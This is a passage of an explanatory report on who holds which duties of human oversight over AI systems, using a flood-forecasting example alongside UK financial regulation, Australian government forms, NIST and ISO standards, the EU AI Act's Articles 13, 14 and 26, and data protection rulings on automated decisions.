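A director who signs the flood threshold and the agent's list of permitted actions takes on two duties. The flood region has many more to assign, most of them to people the director doesn't employ. For example, someone has to tell the modellers when a gauge moves, and someone has to answer the phone at 3 a.m. Institutions usually assign such duties by using a responsibility matrix or the three lines model, or by naming senior officers. All three methods are older than today's AI.

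### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table that lists tasks and shows each person's part in them. Managers often call it RACI, after its four labels. The person marked R (responsible) does the task, and the person marked A (accountable) answers for it. People marked C (consulted) give their views beforehand, and people marked I (informed) hear what happened. Each task should normally have only one accountable person, because two may each assume that the other is paying attention.

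The matrix helps expose gaps while there is still time to fix them. For example, the region might write down "tell the modellers when a gauge moves" and find that it can't agree on whose name to put beside it.

But a letter records what someone is supposed to do, not whether they can do it. Suppose the district officer has a C (consulted) beside "order an evacuation". The C doesn't specify whether the director must wait for the officer's view or only send an email, or whether the order goes ahead if the officer objects. An I (informed) has no deadline, so the modellers could switch off the model on Monday and still meet the requirement by telling the director at Friday's meeting. An A (accountable) is also weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, because the person marked A answers to nobody unless the region also decides who may question them.

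A matrix can also fail to distinguish duties from powers. Only one person should have the duty to decide whether a failing model stays on, but several can safely have the power to switch it off.

### The three lines model

The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, is mainly a way to organise independent oversight. Staff who run an activity manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the governing board. In a bank, the lending department would use a credit model, a separate team would provide effective challenge, and auditors would check whether that team's reviews had led to any changes.

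The model has some weaknesses when the risk comes from AI. People further from the work tend to know less about it, so an auditor may be able to confirm that a validation report exists but not judge whether it is any good. The model also works over months, so it doesn't help a director who has to make a decision the same morning.

It also assumes that one board has authority over everyone. The flood region has no such board, so an auditor in the director's office has no right to open the modellers' files unless a contract grants that right.

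### Named senior officers

A matrix can assign responsibility to a team, which makes it easy for no individual to be at fault. The UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms prevents this by making named individuals responsible. A firm divides its regulated business among senior managers, applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for their approval, and sets out each one's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities. Each manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can take action against a manager who doesn't.

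*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, finds that the regime works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide whether to follow its recommendations. The regime becomes harder to apply when a person only approves actions that the AI has prepared, and hardest when a person only watches the AI act within set limits. A named manager would still be accountable in that last case, but might struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

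The clerk who signs off on 500 outputs a day is an approver in this sense. A senior manager who had to defend the clerk's work would need better evidence than 500 signatures, such as the share of deliberately planted errors the clerk caught.

Mills's conclusions are judgements based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, not on enforcement cases. No firm asked for a different model of accountability, though respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable step. Mills also argues that personal accountability could restrain firms in a race to adopt AI, because a firm can budget for a fine more easily than a manager can accept a personal sanction.

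Most firms may not yet have reached the difficult stage, where AI makes or carries out decisions itself. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 86% of 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents don't represent the whole sector.

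The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice released on 19 October, is the regulator's most recent attempt to apply the regime to AI. It covers tools that firms build, buy or find embedded in other software. It includes 20 short case studies but creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging a decision, and adding the governance afterwards left gaps. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day (who would be the R in a responsibility matrix)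 and who is ultimately accountable (the A).

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The complaint is partly justified. In National Law Review's summary, good practice is for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks, seeking expertise where they need it, which leaves the disputed phrase "reasonable steps" undefined. However, a fixed list of steps would quickly become outdated, and managers might complete it without learning much about their systems.

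The regime covers managers at regulated firms. It requires a named person at a bank to question the supplier closely, but it doesn't require anyone at an unregulated supplier to answer.

### Task and oversight layers

Senior managers don't read scans or review loans themselves, so an institution also has to organise the people below them. Gaube and colleagues' framework separates a task layer, where people do the work with the AI, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in.

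In their example of the tool that reads head CT scans, the task layer includes the tool, the clinicians who use it, and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer who monitors the tool for drift, the software that records diagnoses for them, and the time the hospital sets aside for oversight. Even when every output is correct, the overseers are responsible for problems beyond the tool, such as confirmed bleeds that wait in a queue until morning.

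The framework then divides oversight into at least three layers.

| Layer of oversight | What the overseer watches | Example in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they do harm | A radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient |
| Systemic | Patterns across many cases | A system designer notices drift and eventually retrains the tool |
| Compliance | Whether the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual obligations | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining |

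In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and can pass on problems they can't deal with themselves. For example, a radiologist who notices that the tool has missed a bleed overrides the output for that patient and reports the miss. The safety officer sees similar reports on a dashboard and judges that they form a pattern. The radiology governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients, while the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and tells the digital health team and the vendor.

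This is an advantage over the usual phrase "human in the loop", which suggests that one attentive person is enough. The radiologist at the hospital with the older scanner caught the missed bleed, so real-time oversight there was good, but the hospital had no systemic oversight to stop it from using the wrong tool.

The line between systemic and compliance oversight is less clear, since in both examples someone gets the tool retrained. The difference is that the designer can choose to retrain it, while the compliance officer has the power to insist on it. That may be a good reason to keep the two roles separate, because a designer under pressure to release something else has an incentive to call the drift minor.

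Gaube and colleagues also list what overseers need, and much of their list matches the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers who share the work have to coordinate, and that the intervention has to be feasible in the circumstances. They do not list independence separately, though an overseer could meet every other condition and still depend entirely on the AI system for any sign that something was wrong.

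*Response to Consultation*, by the governance adviser Shankar S, proposes testing whether three things are independent of the AI system: the trigger that calls a person in, the information that person sees, and the means of stopping or overriding the system. Some arrangements call a person in only when the AI reports low confidence, so errors made with high confidence never trigger a review. The response was addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that had asked for comments on AI practices in finance. The adviser is promoting their own framework, but the test is useful without the rest of it.

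### Australia's form for naming people

From September to November 2024, 21 Australian government agencies tested a draft Pilot AI assurance framework. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *9. Accountability*, the framework asked each agency to identify who was responsible for using the AI's outputs (including any decisions based on them), for monitoring the system's performance, and for governing its data. The guidance recommended that, where feasible, one person should not hold all three roles.

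This advice left a large gap because one person could still hold two of the roles. A manager who relied on a fraud score every day could also monitor whether the score still worked, as long as a colleague looked after the data.

The Digital Transformation Agency has since replaced the pilot form with an AI impact assessment tool (*About the AI impact assessment tool*). Its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) gives seven examples of roles instead of three, adding the people who decide to use the system, those who design and maintain it, those who can start and stop it in normal conditions, and those who can stop it immediately to prevent harm. Separating the last two is useful because the manager who schedules maintenance may be unavailable when the system fails.

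The new list is better but less demanding. The agency says the list does not create new requirements for specific roles, and only asks teams to consider spreading the roles among several officers where feasible. The list also combines interpreting an output with acting on it, so an agency could fill in the form without noticing that the decision-maker doesn't understand the score.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires every use of AI covered by the policy to have an accountable owner, whose name and email address go into a register that the agency shares every six months. Business and technology staff can split ownership, which brings in both kinds of knowledge, but the register should then state which owner does the monitoring.

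Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to apply the impact assessment requirement, according to the Digital Transformation Agency, so it is too early to know whether the form improves decisions. According to the guidance, agencies can't reassign every duty. If a law requires a minister to make a decision, a minister who relies on AI outputs without proper validation may not have discharged that duty.

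### NIST and ISO on roles

Govern 2.1 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and to make them clear to staff. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. Map 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document the oversight process.

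The flood region could meet the first two provisions with a good matrix. Map 3.5 is harder to meet because it includes assessing the process as well as writing it down. None of the three provisions specifies how much time an overseer needs or which roles one person may combine.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. It includes a clause on roles, responsibilities and authorities, and organisations can seek certification against it. A certificate is evidence of how an organisation manages its AI, but does not measure how many wrong outputs the organisation's reviewers catch.

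A more specialised standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is in preparation. The November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is subtitled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". The public enquiry listed by Germany's standards body closed on 16 February 2026. The word "guidance" suggests advice rather than requirements, so the standard probably won't settle who must do what.

### Integrators and the gap between supplier and user

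Suppose the river service replaces a damaged gauge and mounts the new one 30 centimetres lower. The same water level now produces a reading 30 centimetres higher. The technicians record the change correctly in their log, and the modellers' software correctly processes the readings it receives. But the model starts raising false flags because nobody was responsible for telling the modellers about the change.

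*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around an AI system into developers, who create it; users, who rely on it; and integrators, who fit it into an organisation's existing technology and decisions. Integrators may be project managers, systems engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines. They tell developers how people will use the system, and make sure users understand what it displays and can question it.

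The paper is about decisions to go to war, but its examples apply more widely. In one, senior US officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. The officials used an ordinary app for a job that needed a way to verify who was in the conversation, and the journalist was included without anyone breaking the app's encryption. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that trained integrators would have caught the problem, but that is easy to claim in hindsight, and the officials might have ignored the integrators.

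They also point out that integrators of AI often lack a clear sign of failure. A code has failed if an enemy reads a coded message and acts on it, but if an AI system advises a government to strike first, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Integrators who work on floods can detect failure more easily because they can compare the system's flags with actual floods.

Either the supplier or the user can employ the integrator. A supplier's integrator can talk to the developers but may leave once the system is running and so miss later changes, such as a moved gauge. A user's integrator stays but may have no right to see the software. The flood region would probably do best to employ its own integrator and require access to the modellers in its contract with the supplier.

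The duties most likely to fall between supplier and user are those that need information from both:

- reporting changes to gauges, and confirming that the modellers have adjusted for them
- telling users about a new version before it goes live
- noticing that a data feed has gone silent
- sending missed floods back to the people who maintain the model
- training new officers after the supplier's first course has ended

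A user can't get rid of its own duties by buying a system. The UK's data protection regulator, in the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, tells organisations that buy an AI system that they keep the primary responsibility for making sure it can produce an explanation for the people it affects. If an off-the-shelf system can't, they may need a second model alongside it. They should also make sure the supplier trains the staff who use it. The regulator is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law. (EU law divides duties between providers and deployers in its own way.)

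### A matrix for the flood region

Suppose the three bodies meet before the season and assign each task to the obvious candidate. The modellers understand the model, so they interpret its flags, validate it and set the threshold. Officers check the flags. The director orders evacuations and, as the most senior person, decides when to stop the model. The table shows whether each of them has the knowledge, authority, time and independence to do their tasks.

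| Task and first choice | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: modellers | Know the model's record but not the blocked culvert | Yes | Yes | Weak: they are describing their own model |
| System validation: modellers | Good on the model, weaker on local floods | Can't restrict how the director uses it | Yes | No: they built it |
| Case check: district officer | Knows the river | Unclear whether a rejection counts | An hour, if the water is far enough away | Only if the officer looks at the river, not the gauge |
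| Threshold setting: modellers | Know the error rates but not the cost of an evacuation | No | Yes, before the season | Weak: complaints about false alarms go to them |
| Action: director | Only as good as the message | Yes | Until 11 a.m., if reachable | Yes |
| Stopping the model: director | Can't tell a faulty model from an unusual storm | Over its use, not over the software | No, if asleep | Yes |

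The obvious candidates fail at least one test in almost every row, and training would fix few of these failures. It might help the director get a little better at recognising a faulty model, but it would not help the modellers judge their own work impartially.

A better matrix moves some tasks and splits others. It includes an extra row for the integrator.

| Task | Does it | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
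|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | District officer, using wording the modellers supply before the season | Head of the river service | Modeller on duty, about silent gauges | Director, within 15 minutes of the flag |
| System validation | Hydrologist from another region | Director | Modellers and officers | Regional council |
| Case check | District officer, at the river | Head of the river service | Duty hydrologist, before any rejection | Director at once, modellers weekly |
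| Threshold setting | Director, from the modellers' table of errors | Director | Residents and officers, before the season | Modellers and duty hydrologist |
| Action | Director, then deputy, then district officer if neither replies by the deadline | Director | District officer | School and residents at once, modellers the same day |
| Stopping the model | Modeller on duty | Head of the modelling centre | Duty hydrologist, if there is time | Director and all officers, immediately |
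| Keeping gauges and model matched | Integrator in the director's office | Director | Gauge technicians and modellers | Duty hydrologist |

Whoever carries out a task needs the knowledge to do it. The officer can interpret a flag using wording the modellers have prepared. The outside hydrologist understands flood models but not these districts, so officers have to be consulted. The people who answer for a task need less detailed knowledge, but enough to notice a bad explanation. The director may not know enough to do this for validation, and should ask the hydrologist to present the findings in person, with the modellers there to dispute them.

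**Authority.** Within one organisation, the person who answers for a task can usually give orders to the person who does it. Here, the director answers for the validation but can't make the modellers hand over their records. The head of the modelling centre answers for stopping the model but doesn't report to anyone in the director's office. The matrix therefore needs to be in a written agreement that all three bodies sign. The agreement should give the hydrologist access to the records, make the officer's rejection count once the duty hydrologist has reviewed it, and let the duty modeller stop the model without asking permission.

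On a morning with one flag, the officer's message adds 15 minutes to the inspection and review, which still leaves 75 minutes before the director's 11 a.m. deadline. But one storm can flag eight districts at once. Officers reject about half of all flags, so the hydrologist might have four rejections to review at half an hour each. The reviews can't start until the officers finish at the river at 9:15, so the fourth would end at 11:15, after the deadline. For such days, the region needs either a second hydrologist on call or a rule for handling rejections that nobody has had time to review.

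The director may also be out of reach. If the director can be reached 90% of the time, about 7 of a season's 67 flags will arrive when nobody can order an evacuation. A deputy who is just as easy to reach would cut this to fewer than one, if their absences are unrelated. A storm that brings down the phone network would cut off both, so the officer has to be third in line.

The officer's inspection gives information that doesn't come from the model, but the officer inspects only after the model raises a flag. The trigger therefore isn't independent by Shankar S's test, and the 2 floods that the model missed last season would not have prompted an inspection. Officers should also go out when a resident phones or when they see something worrying themselves.

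The modeller on duty may be slow to stop a model that colleagues built, and may be watching a dashboard that relies on the same faulty data as the model. The duty hydrologist should also have the power to stop the model after calls from officers, while the modeller keeps the duty to watch for failures. The director probably chose the model, and so may also want the validation to go well. Sending the hydrologist's report straight to the regional council makes a bad result harder to hide. The council can also question the director about the threshold and the evacuations, where the director both does the work and answers for it.

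The roles cannot be kept separate if neither the director nor the deputy replies by the deadline. The district officer who interpreted the flag and checked the river then also has to decide whether to close the school. The officer should act rather than wait for a more independent person, because waiting could leave children in the building when the water arrives. The next morning, someone from outside the river service should review the decision with the officer.

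## What the law and its technical standards require

A hospital, a bank or a police force often can't divide the work as freely as the three bodies in the flood region could, because laws and government rules already settle some entries in its matrix. The most detailed of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, divides most duties between the provider, the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

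Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and the others are on a list that includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Flood forecasting is not named on the list, but software used to decide where emergency services go first is included, so the region's model might count as high-risk if the director used it to send out rescue crews. A model that only warns of high water may well fall outside the rules, though the region could still follow them voluntarily.

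Providers also judge for themselves whether a listed system is exempt from the rules. A system is exempt if it does only limited work, such as preparing a file for a person to assess, and poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The provider must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act.

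### Interpretable outputs

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output "and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and how that was measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe the data it needs.

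If the Act covered the flood model, the modellers would probably have to explain that "flood" means a river above its bank and warn that the model has no data on culverts. But they would write these instructions before the season, so they couldn't include the fact that the culvert by the school is half blocked this morning.

The modellers could also comply with Article 13 and still leave the director badly misinformed. They could report two measures of accuracy, that the system catches 90% of floods and raises a false flag on 5% of dry days, without saying that only 27% of flags are right. That last figure differs between regions, so somebody at the deployer has to work it out, and Article 13 doesn't assign that job to anyone. The instructions only have to be comprehensible to "deployers", which are usually organisations, so a manual could be clear to the engineer who installs the system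 and never reach the director.

### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In every case, it must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

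| What overseers must be able to do | In the flood region |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Notice that a gauge has gone silent |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that nearly three flags in four are false |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain that a score near 0.8 has meant a 40% chance of flooding |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Ignore a flag caused by a broken gauge |
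| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Suspend the model and send officers wherever the upstream gauge passes three metres |

The list comes close to the powers the flood region needs, but it leaves out escalation. An officer who doubts a flag could accept or disregard it, but would have no right to ask a hydrologist first.

The duty about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending professionals followed a biased AI despite a warning. A provider could put the same warning on every screen and reasonably argue that it had complied.

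Nor can software make an overseer want to reduce the risk, which is one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14's most exact rule, by far, covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

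EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to lead to someone's detention.

If police in an EU country had handled the Robert Williams case, two trained people would have compared the blurry still with his licence photo, unless national law had waived the two-person check. One of them might well have rejected the match, but the resemblance could also have misled them both.

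The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires police who search recorded footage to request authorisation no later than 48 hours after using the system, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime, which probably covers a search that starts from a video of the theft. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on" the system's output. That wording leaves room for a detective to argue that a match followed by a photo lineup is more than a match alone, an argument that Detroit's settlement rules out.

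### Competent people with authority

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is the closest the Act comes to assigning responsibility to a named person. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could appoint one consultant, a committee or an outside contractor.

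The article sets no minimum for competence, training, authority or support. A clerk who reviews 500 outputs a day might know the work, have completed a course and have full power to reject an output, but have less than a minute for each. A regulator could reasonably decide that so little time isn't "necessary support". Until one does, employers will have to guess how much time is enough.

The Act would also be hard to apply to the flood region, which has three bodies to fit into the Act's two main roles. The modelling centre would be the provider and the director's office would be a deployer. The river service, which employs the officers who check the flags, might be a second deployer or only a source of advice. If it only gives advice, Article 26 places no duties on the people with the most local knowledge.

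The region's matrix, which makes the modeller on duty responsible for stopping a failing model, would also need correcting. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The director's office couldn't leave that entirely to the modellers and would need someone of its own to watch for such risks, preferably someone who hears from the officers.

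Deployers must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty might cover readings from the gauge that technicians mounted too low, but only if the organisation that controls the gauge is a deployer.

The larger omission is system validation. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, but not to test it locally before use. A hospital could comply by buying a sepsis model tested elsewhere and following the manual, even though hospitals that tested Epic's model got quite different results from one another. A separate article requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. That assessment should make them think about who could be harmed, but it doesn't replace counting the cases a system misses. Banks and other financial institutions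 can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

A body that puts a system to a new use can take on a provider's duties. Suppose the roads agency uses flood flags to decide when to close an underpass. Safety components in road traffic management are on the high-risk list, so the agency might turn an ordinary flood model into a high-risk system and become its provider. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the modellers would then have to tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. They could avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn their model into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably add this statement to their contracts.

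Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account the context of use and the people affected. The original Act called for a sufficient level of literacy. The July 2026 amendments softened this, and employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course for river officers would probably satisfy the duty, even if they could not explain afterwards what a flag meant.

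### Why the high-risk duties start in 2027

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The two main reasons the legislators gave were that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late.

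Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The flood region's model would have to comply by then if it counted as high-risk, but a private lender could keep using an old credit model indefinitely without complying.

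As a result, a supplier that knows how to make its scores easier to interpret might hold back the improvement if the redesign would bring the whole system under the Act. Legislators made the exemption because companies can't easily rebuild products for rules whose technical details don't exist yet. But the longer a system stays unchanged, the less likely its original test results are to describe how it performs now.

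### How a standard creates a presumption

An engineer can't build directly to a requirement that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Harmonised European standards are supposed to turn such requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gains legal effect in several steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it.
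2. Their experts draft it, and national members and others comment on the draft.
3. The standards bodies publish the finished text.
4. The Commission checks it against the Act.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Suppose a standard required a stop control to work within two seconds. A provider whose control worked in one second could show the test result, and an authority that still thought the control unsafe would have to prove it. Without the standard, the provider would have to argue that one second was fast enough.

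Providers can comply without following the standards, but many will want the legal certainty that standards give. The presumption of conformity doesn't cover everything that happens after the sale. A hospital can't justify relying on an exhausted reviewer by showing that the software's stop button met a European standard. General management standards don't give the same protection, and the Commission notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not aligned with the quality management the Act requires.

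The standards are well behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write them, accepted the first request in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 they set a new target of late 2026 and adopted emergency measures to meet it. Under these measures, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public consultation, known as the enquiry, the bodies would skip the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

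Even if a hospital spots a mistake during the enquiry, the mistake may therefore remain in the first published standard. If the Commission then misses it, providers that follow the standard will still be presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and they had little time for a second round with the law's start date approaching. Still, action on users' comments will be delayed, even though users are the people most likely to know which oversight measures fail in practice.

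After the standards bodies approve a standard, its reference must still appear in the Official Journal before a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI providers, among those published in 2026. After the vote on it closed in June, a catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked it "Not Harmonized". A provider could still learn a good deal from following such a standard before its reference appears.

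### The draft standard on human oversight

The most important standard for Article 14 is the draft standard prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. Oversight was originally grouped with logging and transparency in the broader Part 1. AESIA listed it there in December 2025, and in February 2026 VDE still expected Part 1 to cover it, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The German project for a separate Part 3 began on 29 May.

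Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Only the contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is free, and the price of the draft starts at €105.20. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires providers to do.

Several headings deal with time, including "Reaction timeframe" and one on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The flood director has three hours between an 8 a.m. flag and the deadline for ordering an evacuation, but nobody has time to step in when an AI agent carries out 500 actions in a minute. A useful standard would require the provider to determine which of these situations its system creates, and forbid it from relying on human review where people cannot intervene in time. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", would apply to the morning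 when eight districts are flagged at once because of one storm.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories.

| Category in the draft | A possible example in the flood region | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Comparing the season's flags with its floods | Anything that needs action today |
| Alert-triggered intervention | An officer inspects the river after a flag | The 2 floods the model didn't flag |
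| Continuous monitoring | The modeller on duty watches the gauges all night | Faults that don't show on the dashboard |

The categories are sensible, and a region would want all three. A provider that chose only alerts would leave its customers unprotected against omissions.

One heading covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. The testing requirement would go further than Article 14, but the part on testing can't be longer than a page, because both headings and the one after them start on page 21. That is very little room for a hard problem, since a provider that tested users only with easy-to-spot errors could report that they were almost immune to automation bias.

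Two headings cover interpretation, one on support for the people who oversee the system and one on their training material. Separate headings, which closely follow the wording of Article 14, cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, the draft has a heading on technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". If this means the software withholds a match until the reviewers have finished, the safeguard would be stronger than a policy requiring officers to wait. Other headings cover the reviewers' independence and competence. Independence presumably includes hiding each reviewer's answer from the other.

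The provider specifies some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The draft has headings on the conditions for these measures and on limits to the remaining risk. Without such limits, a provider could deal with a dangerous fault by telling the deployer to watch out for it.

No heading in the draft mentions local expertise, escalation or the people affected by a decision. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector, which may explain the omissions. A document covering every sector can hardly specify local knowledge for each job, such as where a flood officer's culverts are. But it could require providers to tell customers what kind of local knowledge overseers will need, and the final version might do so.

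### When a score counts as the decision

The AI Act regulates AI systems, while data protection law, which already applies in the EU, gives rights to the people whose data those systems use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent, most of which include a right to human intervention.

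On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain her score and correct her data. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

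The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had no good way to challenge the score that determined it, because the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency could say it hadn't made a decision.

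The ruling can therefore impose duties on a supplier that never meets the customer. It also leaves unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly does, but the answer is less clear for one that refuses 60. The refusal rate alone can also mislead, because careful loan officers might agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. A court would want to know what else the officers looked at and whether that information ever changed their minds.

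SCHUFA could fairly object that it doesn't control how its customers use its scores. If one lender treats a score as a rule and another treats the same score as a hint, SCHUFA is making decisions for the first and only supplying information to the second. It would need to ask how each lender uses the score, which it had little reason to do before. That requirement seems reasonable, because otherwise the person who was refused has nobody to question.

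The ruling wouldn't help a resident of the flood region, because a flag concerns a district and uses no personal data. A fraud score for a benefit claimant is much closer to the case the court decided.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

By contrast, UK law has since 5 February 2026 counted a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, applies this test to law enforcement, and the UK GDPR applies a parallel test to most other organisations. Under both, the organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

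An organisation that fails the test can usually still automate the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

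Police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The reviewer may then be the affected person's only protection, because people can't contest decisions they don't know about.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The final version is meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Under the draft, a reviewer's involvement must be active rather than token, and the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

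Designing a system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before any case arrives. By this reasoning, an engineer who spends a month choosing the cut-off for a fraud score has played no part in the decision about any claimant. The draft does exclude software that only applies a rule a person has set, such as software that refuses certain types of payment card. The two could be hard to tell apart, because a cut-off is also a rule that a person set. The better distinction is probably whether the software replaces a judgement about the person, as the fraud score does and the card rule doesn't.

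Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions have meaningful human involvement. From March 2025 to January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. Many said the tools supported human decisions, but the ICO found that people often had no meaningful involvement, according to Inside Privacy. These employers had volunteered, so the problem may be worse among others.

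This finding is hard to reconcile with another ICO document from the same month, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). It reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. The recruitment evidence suggests that the label doesn't justify that inference. The update also reports that 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, and 67% say they check them significantly. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the checks caught.

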